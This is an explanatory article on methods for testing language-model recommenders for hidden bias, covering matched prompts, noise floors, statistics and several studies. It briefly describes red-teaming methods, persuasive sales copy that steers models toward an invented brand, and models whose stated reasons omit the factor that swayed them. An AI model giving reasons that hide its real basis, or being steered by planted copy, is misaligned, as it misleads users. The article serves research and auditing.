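# Testing language models for hidden biases in their recommendations by manipulating prompts

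## What the tests look for and where the method comes from

Language models now recommend products, flights, job candidates and medical treatments, in chat and inside other companies' software. A detail that should be irrelevant, such as a name or a position in a list, sometimes changes what they recommend. Researchers test for these effects by varying the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers, and comparing the recommendations.

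Suppose two people type the same request into the same travel app on the same morning: "I need to be in Atlanta by noon on Tuesday." The app passes the request to a language model, along with a list of forty flights and a short profile of the user that includes their occupation. The model recommends a $540 ticket to Dana, a surgeon, and a $210 ticket to Chris, a school caretaker. Both flights land before noon.

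A recommendation here is any choice, ranking or shortlist that a model makes among options, including yes/no decisions such as whether to interview a candidate. Dana's and Chris's prompts are a matched pair if they differ only in the feature under test, which here is occupation. If the profiles also gave different home cities, a tester couldn't tell which difference had changed the recommended ticket. Each prompt also includes standing instructions from the app's operator ("Recommend one flight and give a reason"), which the model reads first. These instructions are called the system prompt, and a tester has to either keep them fixed too or change them on purpose.

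One pair proves very little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. A bias is a systematic shift in recommendations caused by one feature of the input, and it takes many pairs to establish one. A tester who already suspects that the app responds to signs of wealth can test this faster with an adversarial prompt, which is built to make a suspected fault appear. For example, the profile might mention a yacht, and the list might hold two flights of almost equal merit. A failure on such a prompt shows that the fault exists, but not how often ordinary travellers meet it.

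A systematic shift is not necessarily unfair. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use "bias" descriptively and treat unfairness as a separate judgement that depends on the task. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models identical requests from invented users whose emails and profiles differed. Eight of the models steered wealthier users towards more expensive options, and the flights Claude Opus 4.8 recommended to them cost $198 more on average. The researchers acknowledge that this gap alone doesn't show whether anyone is worse off, since a rich traveller may want the better seat. The harm is clearer when the user has asked for the cheapest fare. In one such run, the model read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although a $91 economy ticket was on the list.

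### Standing preference, cue sensitivity and steerability

Published studies often put three properties of a model under the one word "bias". They need different tests, and they support different conclusions.

A standing preference is what the model favours when nothing in the prompt separates the options. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models short questions about 42 kinds of brand. The models mostly answered Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. For airlines, the answer changed from Delta to Singapore Airlines. When Parikh asked for a recommendation and then for a single pick, the most common answer differed from the most common "name a brand" answer in 26 of the 42 categories. The naming question serves as a control because it separates the brand a model favours from the brand that is merely famous.

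Cue sensitivity is how much a feature that should not count changes the recommendation. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured it in dollars. The audit measured how much a higher fee lowers a doctor's chance of being chosen, then expressed every other signal as the fee cut that would have the same effect. A name that signals a woman was worth $12.50 a visit, a Hispanic or South Asian name about $14, and first place in the list $11. A rise in patient rating from 3.9 to 4.7 was worth $157. The irrelevant cues therefore had a real effect, but a small one compared with the rating, which patients would want to count.

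Steerability is how far someone can push the recommendation towards a chosen target by searching for the right wording. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) set a real skincare brand against an invented one with the same rating, price, reviews and ingredients, then tried five kinds of sales copy on the invented brand. Without the copy, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. Claims of authority, such as a fabricated clinical trial, raised that to 73%, while warnings of scarce stock raised it to only 12%.

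The unknown brands' 73% win rate reflects a seller's wording, which worked against the models' standing preference. When Chu and Hou offered the same models ten products that differed only in name, the real brand won all 670 valid trials. Chu and Hou complain that earlier work treated brand bias as a stable tendency but measured it with attacks, namely fabricated descriptions and planted instructions. A successful attack is evidence about a model's security, but it is weak evidence of which brand the model would have favoured without the attack.

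### Why a bias stays out of sight

A hidden bias is one that ordinary use, simple tests or the model's stated reasons do not reveal. Often a clear difference in quality between the options conceals it. When Chu and Hou gave an invented brand better specifications than a real one, the models chose the real brand in only 1.7 to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. A test that used only clearly unequal products would therefore have found almost no brand bias. Chu and Hou estimated that a rating lead of 0.075 stars was enough for the invented brand to be chosen half the time.

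In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore construct near ties, in which the best option is only slightly better than the others. In their recruitment test, the best candidate meets all three criteria (education, experience and skills) and every rival meets exactly two. They then add a distraction to a rival, such as a fake endorsement, and count how often the model switches. They warn against using exact ties because chance would then decide the outcome and bias could not be distinguished from noise. This seems too strong as a general rule, since Chu and Hou's test with identical products had the same winner 670 times in a row. An exact tie can clearly expose a standing preference, but it has no right answer, so it cannot show that the bias made the model choose worse.

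A model's explanation of its decision does not reliably reveal a hidden bias. Arcuschin and colleagues show two loan applications that differ only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, finding that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither answer cited religion as a reason. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The researchers call a bias "unverbalized" when it changes decisions but is not cited in the stated reasoning.

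Simple tests can also fail to trigger the bias. Salimian, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations*, asked GPT-4.1-mini which of two social groups is always unable to afford food, and it answered that neither is. When they first told it the question was purely hypothetical, it picked one. Across six models and 385 such questions, rewording produced 5 to 26% more biased answers. These questions asked about stereotypes directly, unlike a request for a flight or a shortlist, but a similar effect appears in hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found gaps between groups of under 2% when they gave open models bare prompts, and of up to 12% when prompts included realistic company details.

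### From résumés to chatbots

Researchers used matched pairs to test for discrimination long before language models existed. By 1970, British researchers were sending employers applications from fictitious minority and majority candidates, though some of the early tests gave the two candidates different educations, so the pairs were not properly matched. Most later work copies a 2004 study by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They took distinctively White and distinctively African-American first names from Massachusetts birth records and checked in a street survey that people read the names as intended. They then assigned the names at random, so the same résumé was sent sometimes with a White name and sometimes with an African-American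 one.

Résumés with White names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American names 6.45%. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so having a White name helped about as much as eight more years of experience. The fee equivalents in the doctor audit use the same kind of comparison. Better credentials also helped applicants with White names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8%. The rate for African-American names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

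Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that some employers may not notice a name, and that others may read social class into it as well as race. They tested the class explanation with data on mothers' education and found little support for it, but every test that uses a name to stand for a group still faces this general difficulty. Averages can also mislead by hiding differences between companies. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies and found an average gap of 2.1 percentage points, with wide variation from one company to the next.

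Researchers later applied the design to software, starting with search engines. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) describes a 2013 audit that found about 11.7% of Google results differed between otherwise identical users. Language models allow an even cleaner comparison. Bertrand and Mullainathan could hardly send one employer the same résumé under two names, so they had to compare averages over many employers. A tester can give the same model both versions of a prompt in separate sessions with no stored memory, so the model has no trace of the first when it answers the second.

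Adversarial prompts come from a separate tradition called red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) define it as probing a model adversarially for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. They paid 324 crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn, a worker saw two replies and marked the more harmful one, and the team used those marks to train safer versions. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, but about 50 people made about 80% of them, so even a large red team may explore a fairly narrow range of faults.

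Earlier that year Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a second model as the attacker. One model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier flags the offensive answers. Before the attacking model had any special training, half a million of its questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. After the researchers trained it to provoke offensive replies, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it kept repeating one trick that worked. The 40% rate measures how effective the attack was and would be a poor guide to how often users see offensive replies.

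Red teaming of this kind works only when an output looks bad by itself, and a biased recommendation usually doesn't. A $540 flight looks fine unless someone compares it with what Chris was offered. Perez and colleagues addressed a version of this problem in one experiment. They had a model generate 10,000 names of groups and 100,000 question templates, put each group into the templates, and compared how often the replies were offensive when only the group changed. This is similar to a résumé audit, except that the list of names isn't fixed in advance, and it turned up groups that few people would have listed beforehand. For instance, the chatbot talked offensively about white men more often than about Jains. The generated groups also included "Gnomes", and Perez and colleagues advise using the method only to find candidates for people to review.

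Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*, brought the comparison to recommendations themselves, in what they believed was the first study of fairness in language models used as recommenders. Their benchmark, FaiRLLM, starts from a neutral request: the user is a fan of a certain singer or director and wants 20 titles. The test version adds one word or phrase about the user, as in "a female fan". Zhang and colleagues ran this for 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, among them race, religion, age and occupation. They then measured how far each group's list overlapped with the neutral list. One of their measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of titles that two lists share divided by the number of distinct titles in both:

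J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The unfairness score for an attribute is the highest average similarity among its groups minus the lowest. For music, the widest gap was for religion, where similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.71. With full lists of 20, that is roughly 15.8 shared songs against 16.5, a difference of less than one song. The gaps were larger for films. For race, similarity ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, or about ten shared titles against thirteen.

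These scores are harder to interpret than the word "unfairness" suggests. Overlap with a neutral list doesn't measure the quality of the recommendations, and a user who mentions a religion or country may want the model to take it into account. Adding almost any word to a prompt can also change a list of 20 titles. Comparing groups helps a little, since every group's prompt has an added word, but it doesn't show how much a harmless word would have changed the list. The score also mixes two of the properties above. It reflects cue sensitivity because it responds to the added word, and something closer to a standing preference because it depends on whose taste the neutral list already resembles.

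### The steps of a test

Later work has added controls for these weaknesses. A full test now goes roughly as follows.

1. Fix the recommendation to measure and the feature that should not move it, and say why it should not. For the flight app, that might be the price of the recommended ticket and the user's occupation, when the user has asked for the cheapest fare.
2. Build matched pairs, with options close enough in quality for a bias to show.
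3. Run identical prompts several times, and also try neutral rewordings, which change the words and keep the meaning. The feature has to move the recommendation by more than these do.
4. Vary the user, the options, the wording and setting of the request, or the commercial interests in the system prompt, one at a time.
5. Search for features that nobody thought to list, and compare the stated reasons with the decisions that changed.
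6. Judge whether each shift is unfair for the task in question.
7. Change the instructions, the information the model receives or the model itself, then test again on prompts that played no part in the repair.

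## Build the comparison and separate an effect from noise

### Write the pairs

Swapping "surgeon" for "school caretaker" in a traveller's profile changes the occupation, but it also makes the prompt a word longer and introduces a rarer phrase, and the model might react to any of these changes. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compared to What?* that a tester can change an occupation or a gender only by changing words, so every edit combines a change in the feature under test with a change in wording.

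Giving both prompts the same slots keeps the effect of wording small. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested clinical agents, which are language models that take an invented patient through triage, tests, prescribing and paperwork. One line in each prompt described the patient. An early version added "with limited English proficiency" for some patients and nothing for the others, so the effect of language could not be separated from that of prompt length. The later version filled the slot for everyone, with either "full English" or "limited English". It also used control prompts that mentioned the patient's eye colour or an invented nationality, to see how the agent reacted to an irrelevant detail or a strange word.

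Paired prompts can also end up differing in unintended ways. In a four-case pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the model declined one of the reference prompts, and the team sent it again with a note that the cases were synthetic. The results then seemed to show a bias: advice to be cautious with controlled drugs changed in three of the four cases for a Black woman on Medicaid, and in three for a patient with limited English. The team discarded both findings because the reference prompt no longer matched the others.

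Names need special care because any one name may have its own associations. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave four open models six cases of acute pain and compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms, using two names for each group. Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than the White men's, but nearly all of the gap came from comparisons with one of the two White men's names. The average difference was 0.133 points on a ten-point scale against Greg Baker and 0.010 against Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model takes White men's pain less seriously. They didn't formally test the difference between the two names, so the result illustrates the risk of using a single name more than it establishes an effect of the name Greg Baker.

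The prompt also has to leave the model something to decide. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case. Two of the models copied that number every time, and the other two copied it in 83% and 61% of responses. A test on those prompts would have found almost no bias in pain ratings, because the models were mostly repeating the patient's rating.

### Fix the settings and repeat the runs

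A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of weighted options. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely option. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeatable. A tester keeps the temperature and seed constant, along with the system prompt, the model version and the amount of reasoning. These settings should match those of the service that people use.

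These settings can matter more than the feature under test. Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B as a compressed copy on their own computer and as a higher-precision copy through a commercial service. On 50 pain cases, the higher-precision copy recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. They found no change in the differences between patient groups, but results from one copy would have poorly predicted how the other prescribes.

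The next step is to run the identical prompt several times. The rerun floor is how often the recommendation changes when nothing in the prompt does. If k of R runs answer yes, the share of run pairs that disagree is

k(R − k) / [R(R − 1)/2]

With seven yeses in ten runs, that is 21 of 45 pairs, or 47%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this for six yes/no decisions in 16 cases, running each case ten times. Their main model, which the calling software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave inconsistent answers in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so part of that higher rate may come from a vague question. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so the inconsistency was confined to the other 21. A tester who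 deliberately builds near ties should therefore expect a higher noise floor than this study found.

The noise floor also has to be measured separately for each model. Across six models it ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the lowest and highest came from models of almost the same size, about four billion parameters. Hosted models can change without notice, and an update halfway through a test could look like a bias, so Bellibatlu and colleagues advise running the two versions of a prompt in mixed order and recording the time of each run.

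Setting the temperature to zero removes much of the randomness, though not always all of it. It eliminated disagreement in three of the four models that the team ran on its own machine, and cut it from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. A model on a commercial server still changed its answer in 22 of 960 comparisons. Servers process many users' requests together, and the makeup of each batch can slightly alter the arithmetic.

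A zero temperature also changes what the test measures. Suppose an app runs at a higher temperature, where the model chooses the more expensive of two flights 51% of the time for a surgeon and 49% of the time for a caretaker. At zero, in a simple one-step choice, the model would always choose the more expensive flight for the surgeon and the cheaper one for the caretaker, although the app's users would see a gap of only two points. Taking a majority vote over several runs raises a similar problem. Voting over five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise floor, but the result describes a service that queries the model five times before answering.

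### Choose a score that keeps the direction

For a yes/no recommendation, the most useful score is usually the difference in rates, which is how often the model recommends the more expensive ticket to surgeons minus how often it recommends it to caretakers. Many studies instead report the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two recommendations differ. The flip rate is easy to explain but detects bias poorly.

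Let p be the chance that the model recommends the dearer ticket to the surgeon, and q the chance for the caretaker. If the runs are independent, the two recommendations differ with probability

F = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the surgeon's prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the caretaker's with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these two rerun floors is

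N = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting one from the other leaves

F − N = (p − q)²

The bias therefore raises the flip rate above the average floor by only the square of its size. With rates of 0.60 and 0.50, the flip rate is 0.50 and the average floor is 0.49, so a ten-point bias adds only one percentage point. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive the same relation and conclude that a flip rate no higher than the floor is not evidence of fairness.

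Measuring the floor on only one of the prompts makes matters worse. If the rates are 0.60 for the reference and 0.70 for the comparison, the flip rate is 0.46, which is below the reference prompt's own floor of 0.48. A tester comparing only those two numbers would see fewer flips when the occupation changes than when the reference prompt is repeated, despite a ten-point bias.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which they aren't if they share a seed. Young and Matthews compared patients using the same seed, which can cancel some of the randomness, but two reruns of one prompt had to use different seeds. The table gives the share of pairs in which the decision to recommend a strong opioid changed when the prompt stated race and sex.

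| Model | Same patient, new seed (rerun floor) | Different patient, same seed | Different patient, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 5.7% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 7.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% |

For three of the four models, changing the patient looks far less disruptive than a rerun in the same-seed column. The fair comparison with the floor is the last column, which differs from it by at most 1.7 points.

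McNemar's test avoids the weakness of the flip rate by comparing how many pairs changed in each direction. Suppose we test the flight app with 2,000 different travel requests, each run once for a surgeon and once for a caretaker. In 1,810 pairs, the model makes the same choice for both. In 120, only the surgeon gets the more expensive ticket, and in 70, only the caretaker does. The surgeon's rate of getting the more expensive ticket is therefore higher by (120 − 70)/2,000, or 2.5 percentage points.

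If occupation made no difference, each of the 190 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (120 − 70) / √(120 + 70) ≈ 3.6

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The 9.5% flip rate would have shown almost nothing of the 2.5-point shift, which would add about one expected flip per 2,000 pairs if it were the same for every request. The automated search for biases by Arcuschin and colleagues also uses McNemar's test.

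A signed test can miss effects that go in opposite directions, because they can cancel out. For example, the app might offer surgeons more expensive flights for conferences and cheaper ones for family visits. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated 300 cases with a ten-point shift in each. The test detected the effect 94% of the time when every shift went the same way, but rejected the hypothesis of no effect only 5% of the time when half went each way. A tester who suspects such a pattern should decide beforehand to analyse conferences and family visits separately.

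With some open models, testers can also see the probability of each answer, which exposes shifts too small to change the choice. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gendered words. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a neutral rewording did. But female wording consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% chance into roughly 38%. The answer rarely changed because the probability was far from 50% for most of these biographies, but the same shift would change it much more often in near ties.

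Lists need other scores. Jaccard overlap, which FaiRLLM used to compare lists of titles, ignores order. If the cheapest flight drops from first place to third in a list of three, the overlap is still a perfect 1, although a user who books the first suggestion now pays more. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top. At each depth d it takes A(d), the share of items that the two lists have in common down to that point, and averages these shares with weights that shrink by a factor w at each step. For lists of n items, with the weights scaled so that identical lists score 1, this is

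RBO = Σ w^(d−1) A(d) / Σ w^(d−1), summing from d = 1 to n

When the cheapest flight moves from first to third and the other two move up, the shares are 0, 1/2 and 1. With w = 0.5 the score is 0.29, and with w = 0.9 it is 0.46. The tester should therefore choose w before seeing the results, based on how far down the list people are likely to read. Both scores measure only how much a list changed. To learn whether surgeons get worse lists, the tester also needs a measure of whether a list got better or worse, such as the average price of the flights or the rank of the cheapest one.

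### Compare with reruns and with neutral rewordings

Rerunning a prompt measures randomness, which averages out over enough runs, while a neutral rewording measures the model's general sensitivity to phrasing. In one of the medical prompts that Yang and colleagues used, "a somewhat intense ache" became "a fairly intense ache". The new wording slightly changes the model's probabilities, so the effect remains at temperature zero and rerunning the prompt won't remove it.

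The baseline rewording has to change about as much text as the edit under test. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rewrite between 5% and 60% of the text in medical cases, then asked a Llama model whether each patient could manage at home. The share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% as GPT-5.2 rewrote more of the text. Comparing a one-word change of gender with a rewritten paragraph would therefore make the gender effect look too small. Yang and colleagues' main baseline changes about the same share of the text as the edit does.

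Against this baseline, some apparent biases are hard to distinguish from ordinary prompt sensitivity. On 919 medical exam questions, swapping the patient's gender changed a DeepSeek-R1 model's answer 14.9% of the time, while neutral rewordings changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a larger version of the model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%. That 1.4-point difference was statistically significant, but much smaller than the raw flip rate of 7.4%.

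Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why reruns alone are not enough. They edited 100 medical cases in four ways, by swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding hesitant phrases, or adding colourful language. Two Llama models then made three triage decisions on each version, which gave 24 combinations of edit, model and decision to test. The edit changed the answers more than reruns did in 14 combinations. It also changed them more than neutral rewording did in only two of those 14, both with colourful language and the smaller model. The two comparisons used different statistics, so Yang and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop from 14 to two to the change of baseline.

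Rewordings can't replace reruns. When each version runs only once at an ordinary temperature, the difference between their outputs reflects both randomness and sensitivity to wording, and the tester can't tell whether more runs would help. A rewording may also change the meaning slightly, especially in a medical case, which would make the noise estimate too high. Reruns avoid this problem because they use identical text.

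Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, a well-known 2021 study of bias in pain treatment. The original found that GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards, refused pain relief to some groups, particularly Asian men, more often than to others. The repeat compared eight groups of patients in 28 pairings and found five significant differences after correction for multiple tests, compared with seven in the original. In four of those five pairings, a neutral rewording of the same size also shifted refusals significantly. Neutral rewordings produced significant shifts in 18 of the 28 pairings, compared with five for changes of race or gender.

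This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the demographic effects were only noise. A matching effect means that harmless edits can also change the model's refusals by a detectable amount, but those edits may not change refusals the same way for every group. Yang and colleagues tested the direction of the effects in a follow-up. After accounting for rewordings, they found no significant evidence that GPT-2 Large refused Black or Asian men more often than White men. This result is stronger evidence against a racial bias than the number of matching effects.

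A bias can be smaller than the effect of a rewording and still be real, because rewordings may push some recommendations up and others down, while a name might push most of them in the same direction. Yang and colleagues re-examined 70 yes/no decisions on which earlier researchers had reported discrimination, and found that none of 14 demographic changes had a larger effect than rewording. However, labelling the applicant as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a yes by 1.00 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance into 73%. The five measures used to compare demographic changes with rewordings ignore direction, so they don't show whether this shift was consistent.

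A better baseline for the flight app would record whether neutral rewordings raise or lower the share of more expensive tickets, and by how much. The tester would write several rewordings and run each on all 2,000 requests. If the changes range from −0.6 to +0.8 percentage points, a shift of 2.5 points for surgeons stands out. If some rewordings change the share by three points, the tester should repeat the comparison with occupation expressed in several different ways before attributing the shift to the occupation itself.

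### Apply both baselines to lists

Small changes in wording can greatly change which brands a model recommends. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, on questions about products such as customer management (CRM) software. Two runs of the same prompt had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.50 to 0.61 in the brands recommended, depending on the model and its settings. The overlap fell to 0.288 after cosmetic changes such as "best CRM" to "top CRM". For lists of ten, that is a drop from about seven shared brands to four or five. The same-prompt figures come from a separately built set of prompts, so part of the gap may reflect different questions.

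Jack, Lehman and colleagues also varied the buyer in *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026). They put one of ten short self-descriptions before each request, such as a London business owner or the head of purchasing at a large American company, and ran each prompt ten times. For GPT-5.4-mini at low reasoning effort, the overlap between brand lists was 0.467 within a persona and 0.346 across personas. For lists of ten brands, that would be about 6.4 shared brands within a persona and 5.1 across personas.

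The two overlap figures are based on different numbers of runs. For the within-persona figure, the researchers split the ten runs into halves, pooled the brands in each half and compared the two pools. For the across-persona figure, they compared pools from all ten runs. A pool of ten runs contains more brands than a pool of five, which can change the overlap even if the persona has no effect. With more runs, both pools include more of the model's regular choices, which raises the overlap, but also more brands that appear only once, which lowers it. The mismatch could therefore have made the persona effect look smaller or larger. Using pools of five runs for both figures would remove the mismatch.

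The audit also lacks a full rewording baseline. In a small check on one persona, changing the opening from "I'm a" to "Acting as a", or dropping it, moved the overlap by up to 0.04, about a third of the 0.12 gap. The overlap of 0.288 in the rewording study can't serve as that baseline because it comes from comparing single runs instead of pools. The persona probably changes the list, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and much of it may be appropriate, since a solo founder and a corporate purchasing department have reasons to want different software.

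Both papers come from Unusual, a company that works on changing how AI models talk about brands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Unusual raises $3.6M to shape how AI models talk about brands* (2026). Its Y Combinator page offers "targeted interventions" for this purpose. The rewording paper argues that tools that count brand mentions over a fixed set of prompts are unreliable, and the persona paper recommends writing separate marketing content for each type of buyer. Unusual therefore has a commercial interest in both conclusions, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the tests with matched numbers of runs.

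### Correct for the number of tests

Comparing each of eight occupations with a reference on five kinds of trip takes 40 tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance even if occupation had no effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The invented result for surgeons has a p-value of about 0.0003, so it is still significant.

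Two other corrections are common. Holm's procedure sorts the results from strongest to weakest and relaxes the threshold after each one that passes, so it detects at least as many effects as Bonferroni with the same protection against a false alarm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a broad search whose results someone will check again.

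The choice of which tests to correct together can change a study's main finding. In November 2026, Young and Matthews extended their audit to 24 configurations of 17 models, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They collected 58,080 responses to their own six cases and 50 cases from Q-Pain, and made 1,386 comparisons with the White male reference. Before correction, 25 comparisons had p-values below 0.05, but none remained significant after they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the whole study.

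Six differences did survive when they applied Holm's procedure separately to each group of seven comparisons, one group for each combination of configuration, case set, way of stating identity, and outcome. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher or offered a Black patient opioids more often. The Q-Pain part of the study contains 102 such groups. With a 5% risk in each, up to about five would be expected to contain a false alarm. The six differences fall in five groups, so chance could explain their number. Chance is a less likely explanation for their shared direction, since 15 of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain rated Black patients' pain slightly higher when the prompt stated race. However, the typical difference was only 0.03 points on the ten-point scale. The models may also share training data, so the 17 results can't be treated as independent.

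### Size the sample and say what it could miss

The number of pairs depends on the smallest difference worth finding and on how often pairs flip. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d when a share D of pairs change, a tester needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × D / d²

The multiplier of 7.84 applies to a single test at the 5% threshold. With D = 0.095 and d = 0.025, the flight app test needs about 1,200 pairs. The stricter threshold for 40 tests raises the multiplier to about 16.6 and the requirement to about 2,500 pairs, so the invented test, with 2,000 pairs, was slightly too small. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many pairs.

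Basing this calculation on a small pilot is risky. Bellibatlu and colleagues estimated their rerun floor at 13.6% from four cases, then at 8.7% from sixteen. To expect 25 changed pairs when there is no bias, a tester would need 184 cases by the first estimate and 289 by the second. Calculated separately for each decision, the number of cases needed ranged from 140 to 1,125.

Repeated runs don't count as new cases, so 200 travel requests run ten times each provide less evidence than 2,000 different requests. The first study by Young and Matthews had 30 or 60 pairs for each patient group, all drawn from six medical cases. If the case is the unit, the six differences can point up or down in only 2⁶ = 64 ways. Even if all six point the same way, the probability of that happening without a real effect is 2/64, or about 0.03, which is too high to pass a correction for seven tests, where the threshold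 is about 0.007. This is why their second study relies mainly on the 50 Q-Pain cases.

When a test finds no bias, the tester should report how large a bias it could have missed. One way is an equivalence test, in which the tester sets a margin in advance and checks whether the whole confidence interval fits inside it. By this standard, the pain audit is convincing about ratings, since 237 of 238 differences in rated pain on the Q-Pain cases were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. It is less conclusive about opioids. The six-case study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, the margin still had to be 16 points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid.

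## Change who is asking

The flight app could learn that Dana is a surgeon from Dana or from a stored profile, or the model might infer it from emails about operating schedules. Dana's writing style might also suggest a region or a social class. A tester can use any of these sources of information to change the user while keeping the request the same, but each one tends to change something else as well.

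### State the attribute

The most direct method is to state the user's attribute in the request, as FaiRLLM did with "a female fan". The tester then knows that the model received the attribute, and can keep nearly all the other words the same. But people seldom mention their race or religion when they ask for a film, so a model could reasonably treat the mention as a sign that it should affect the recommendation.

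Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, built a test around this difficulty. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for universities, or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and used US government statistics to find the racial makeup of each recommended place. When a request included a phrase such as "keep in mind, I am Black", the user's group made up a much larger share of people in the recommended places, except when the user was White. But "keep in mind" is also an instruction, so much of this shift may come from the chatbots following it.

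A prompt can include a similar instruction by accident. In *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, Sah, Lian and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash for films and songs on behalf of users with 31 different stated attributes. In their published example, the neutral user is a fan of Selena Gomez who wants 25 song titles. The comparison user is "a black female fan" who wants songs "based on my personality". The phrase "based on my personality" invites the model to use whatever the prompt says about the user, though it won't create a gap between groups by itself if every group's prompt includes it.

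### Give the model a profile to look up

Personal assistants can also get such facts from stored data, without the user mentioning them. For *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu and colleagues invented 32 users, all named Alex, one for each combination of five attributes with two possible values: finances, job level, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Every wealthy user therefore has a financially troubled counterpart who is the same in the other four attributes.

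Each Alex wants a flight from Denver to Chicago, a health insurance plan or a doctoral programme in computer science. The model searches a fixed catalogue of 200 options and recommends five. Flights cost between $91 and $883, and insurance costs between $85 and $1,350 a month. Prices are the same for everyone, so a model can raise a user's costs only by recommending more expensive options.

The researchers varied the model's access to personal information in 14 ways:

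- no personal information, as a control
- the whole profile in the prompt
- a tool for looking up the profile, with all five attributes available or with one of them blocked (six conditions)
- an inbox, with a limit on how many emails the model could open (six conditions)

They also combined five opening remarks, such as "I need to make a decision soon", with four intentions, such as wanting the cheapest option, which gives 20 trials per user in each condition with personal information. Across 13 models, three domains, 32 users and 13 such conditions, that makes 324,480 trials, and the control runs bring the total to about 325,000.

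The price gap is the difference between two averages:

Δ = P̄(wealthy) − P̄(low-income)

Each P̄ is the mean price of the recommended options, averaged over the 16 users in that group. The researchers used the 16 pairs of twins to test whether a gap could be due to chance. The difference within each pair can be positive or negative, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible combinations of signs, compared with 64 for the six cases in the first pain audit.

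When models could read the whole profile through the tool, the eight that steered wealthier users towards more expensive options did so in every domain with enough valid trials. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect overall, with gaps of $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance. The gaps were $177 on flights and $217 on insurance for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. Some Gemini models invented catalogue entries so often that the researchers dropped five of the 39 combinations of model and domain.

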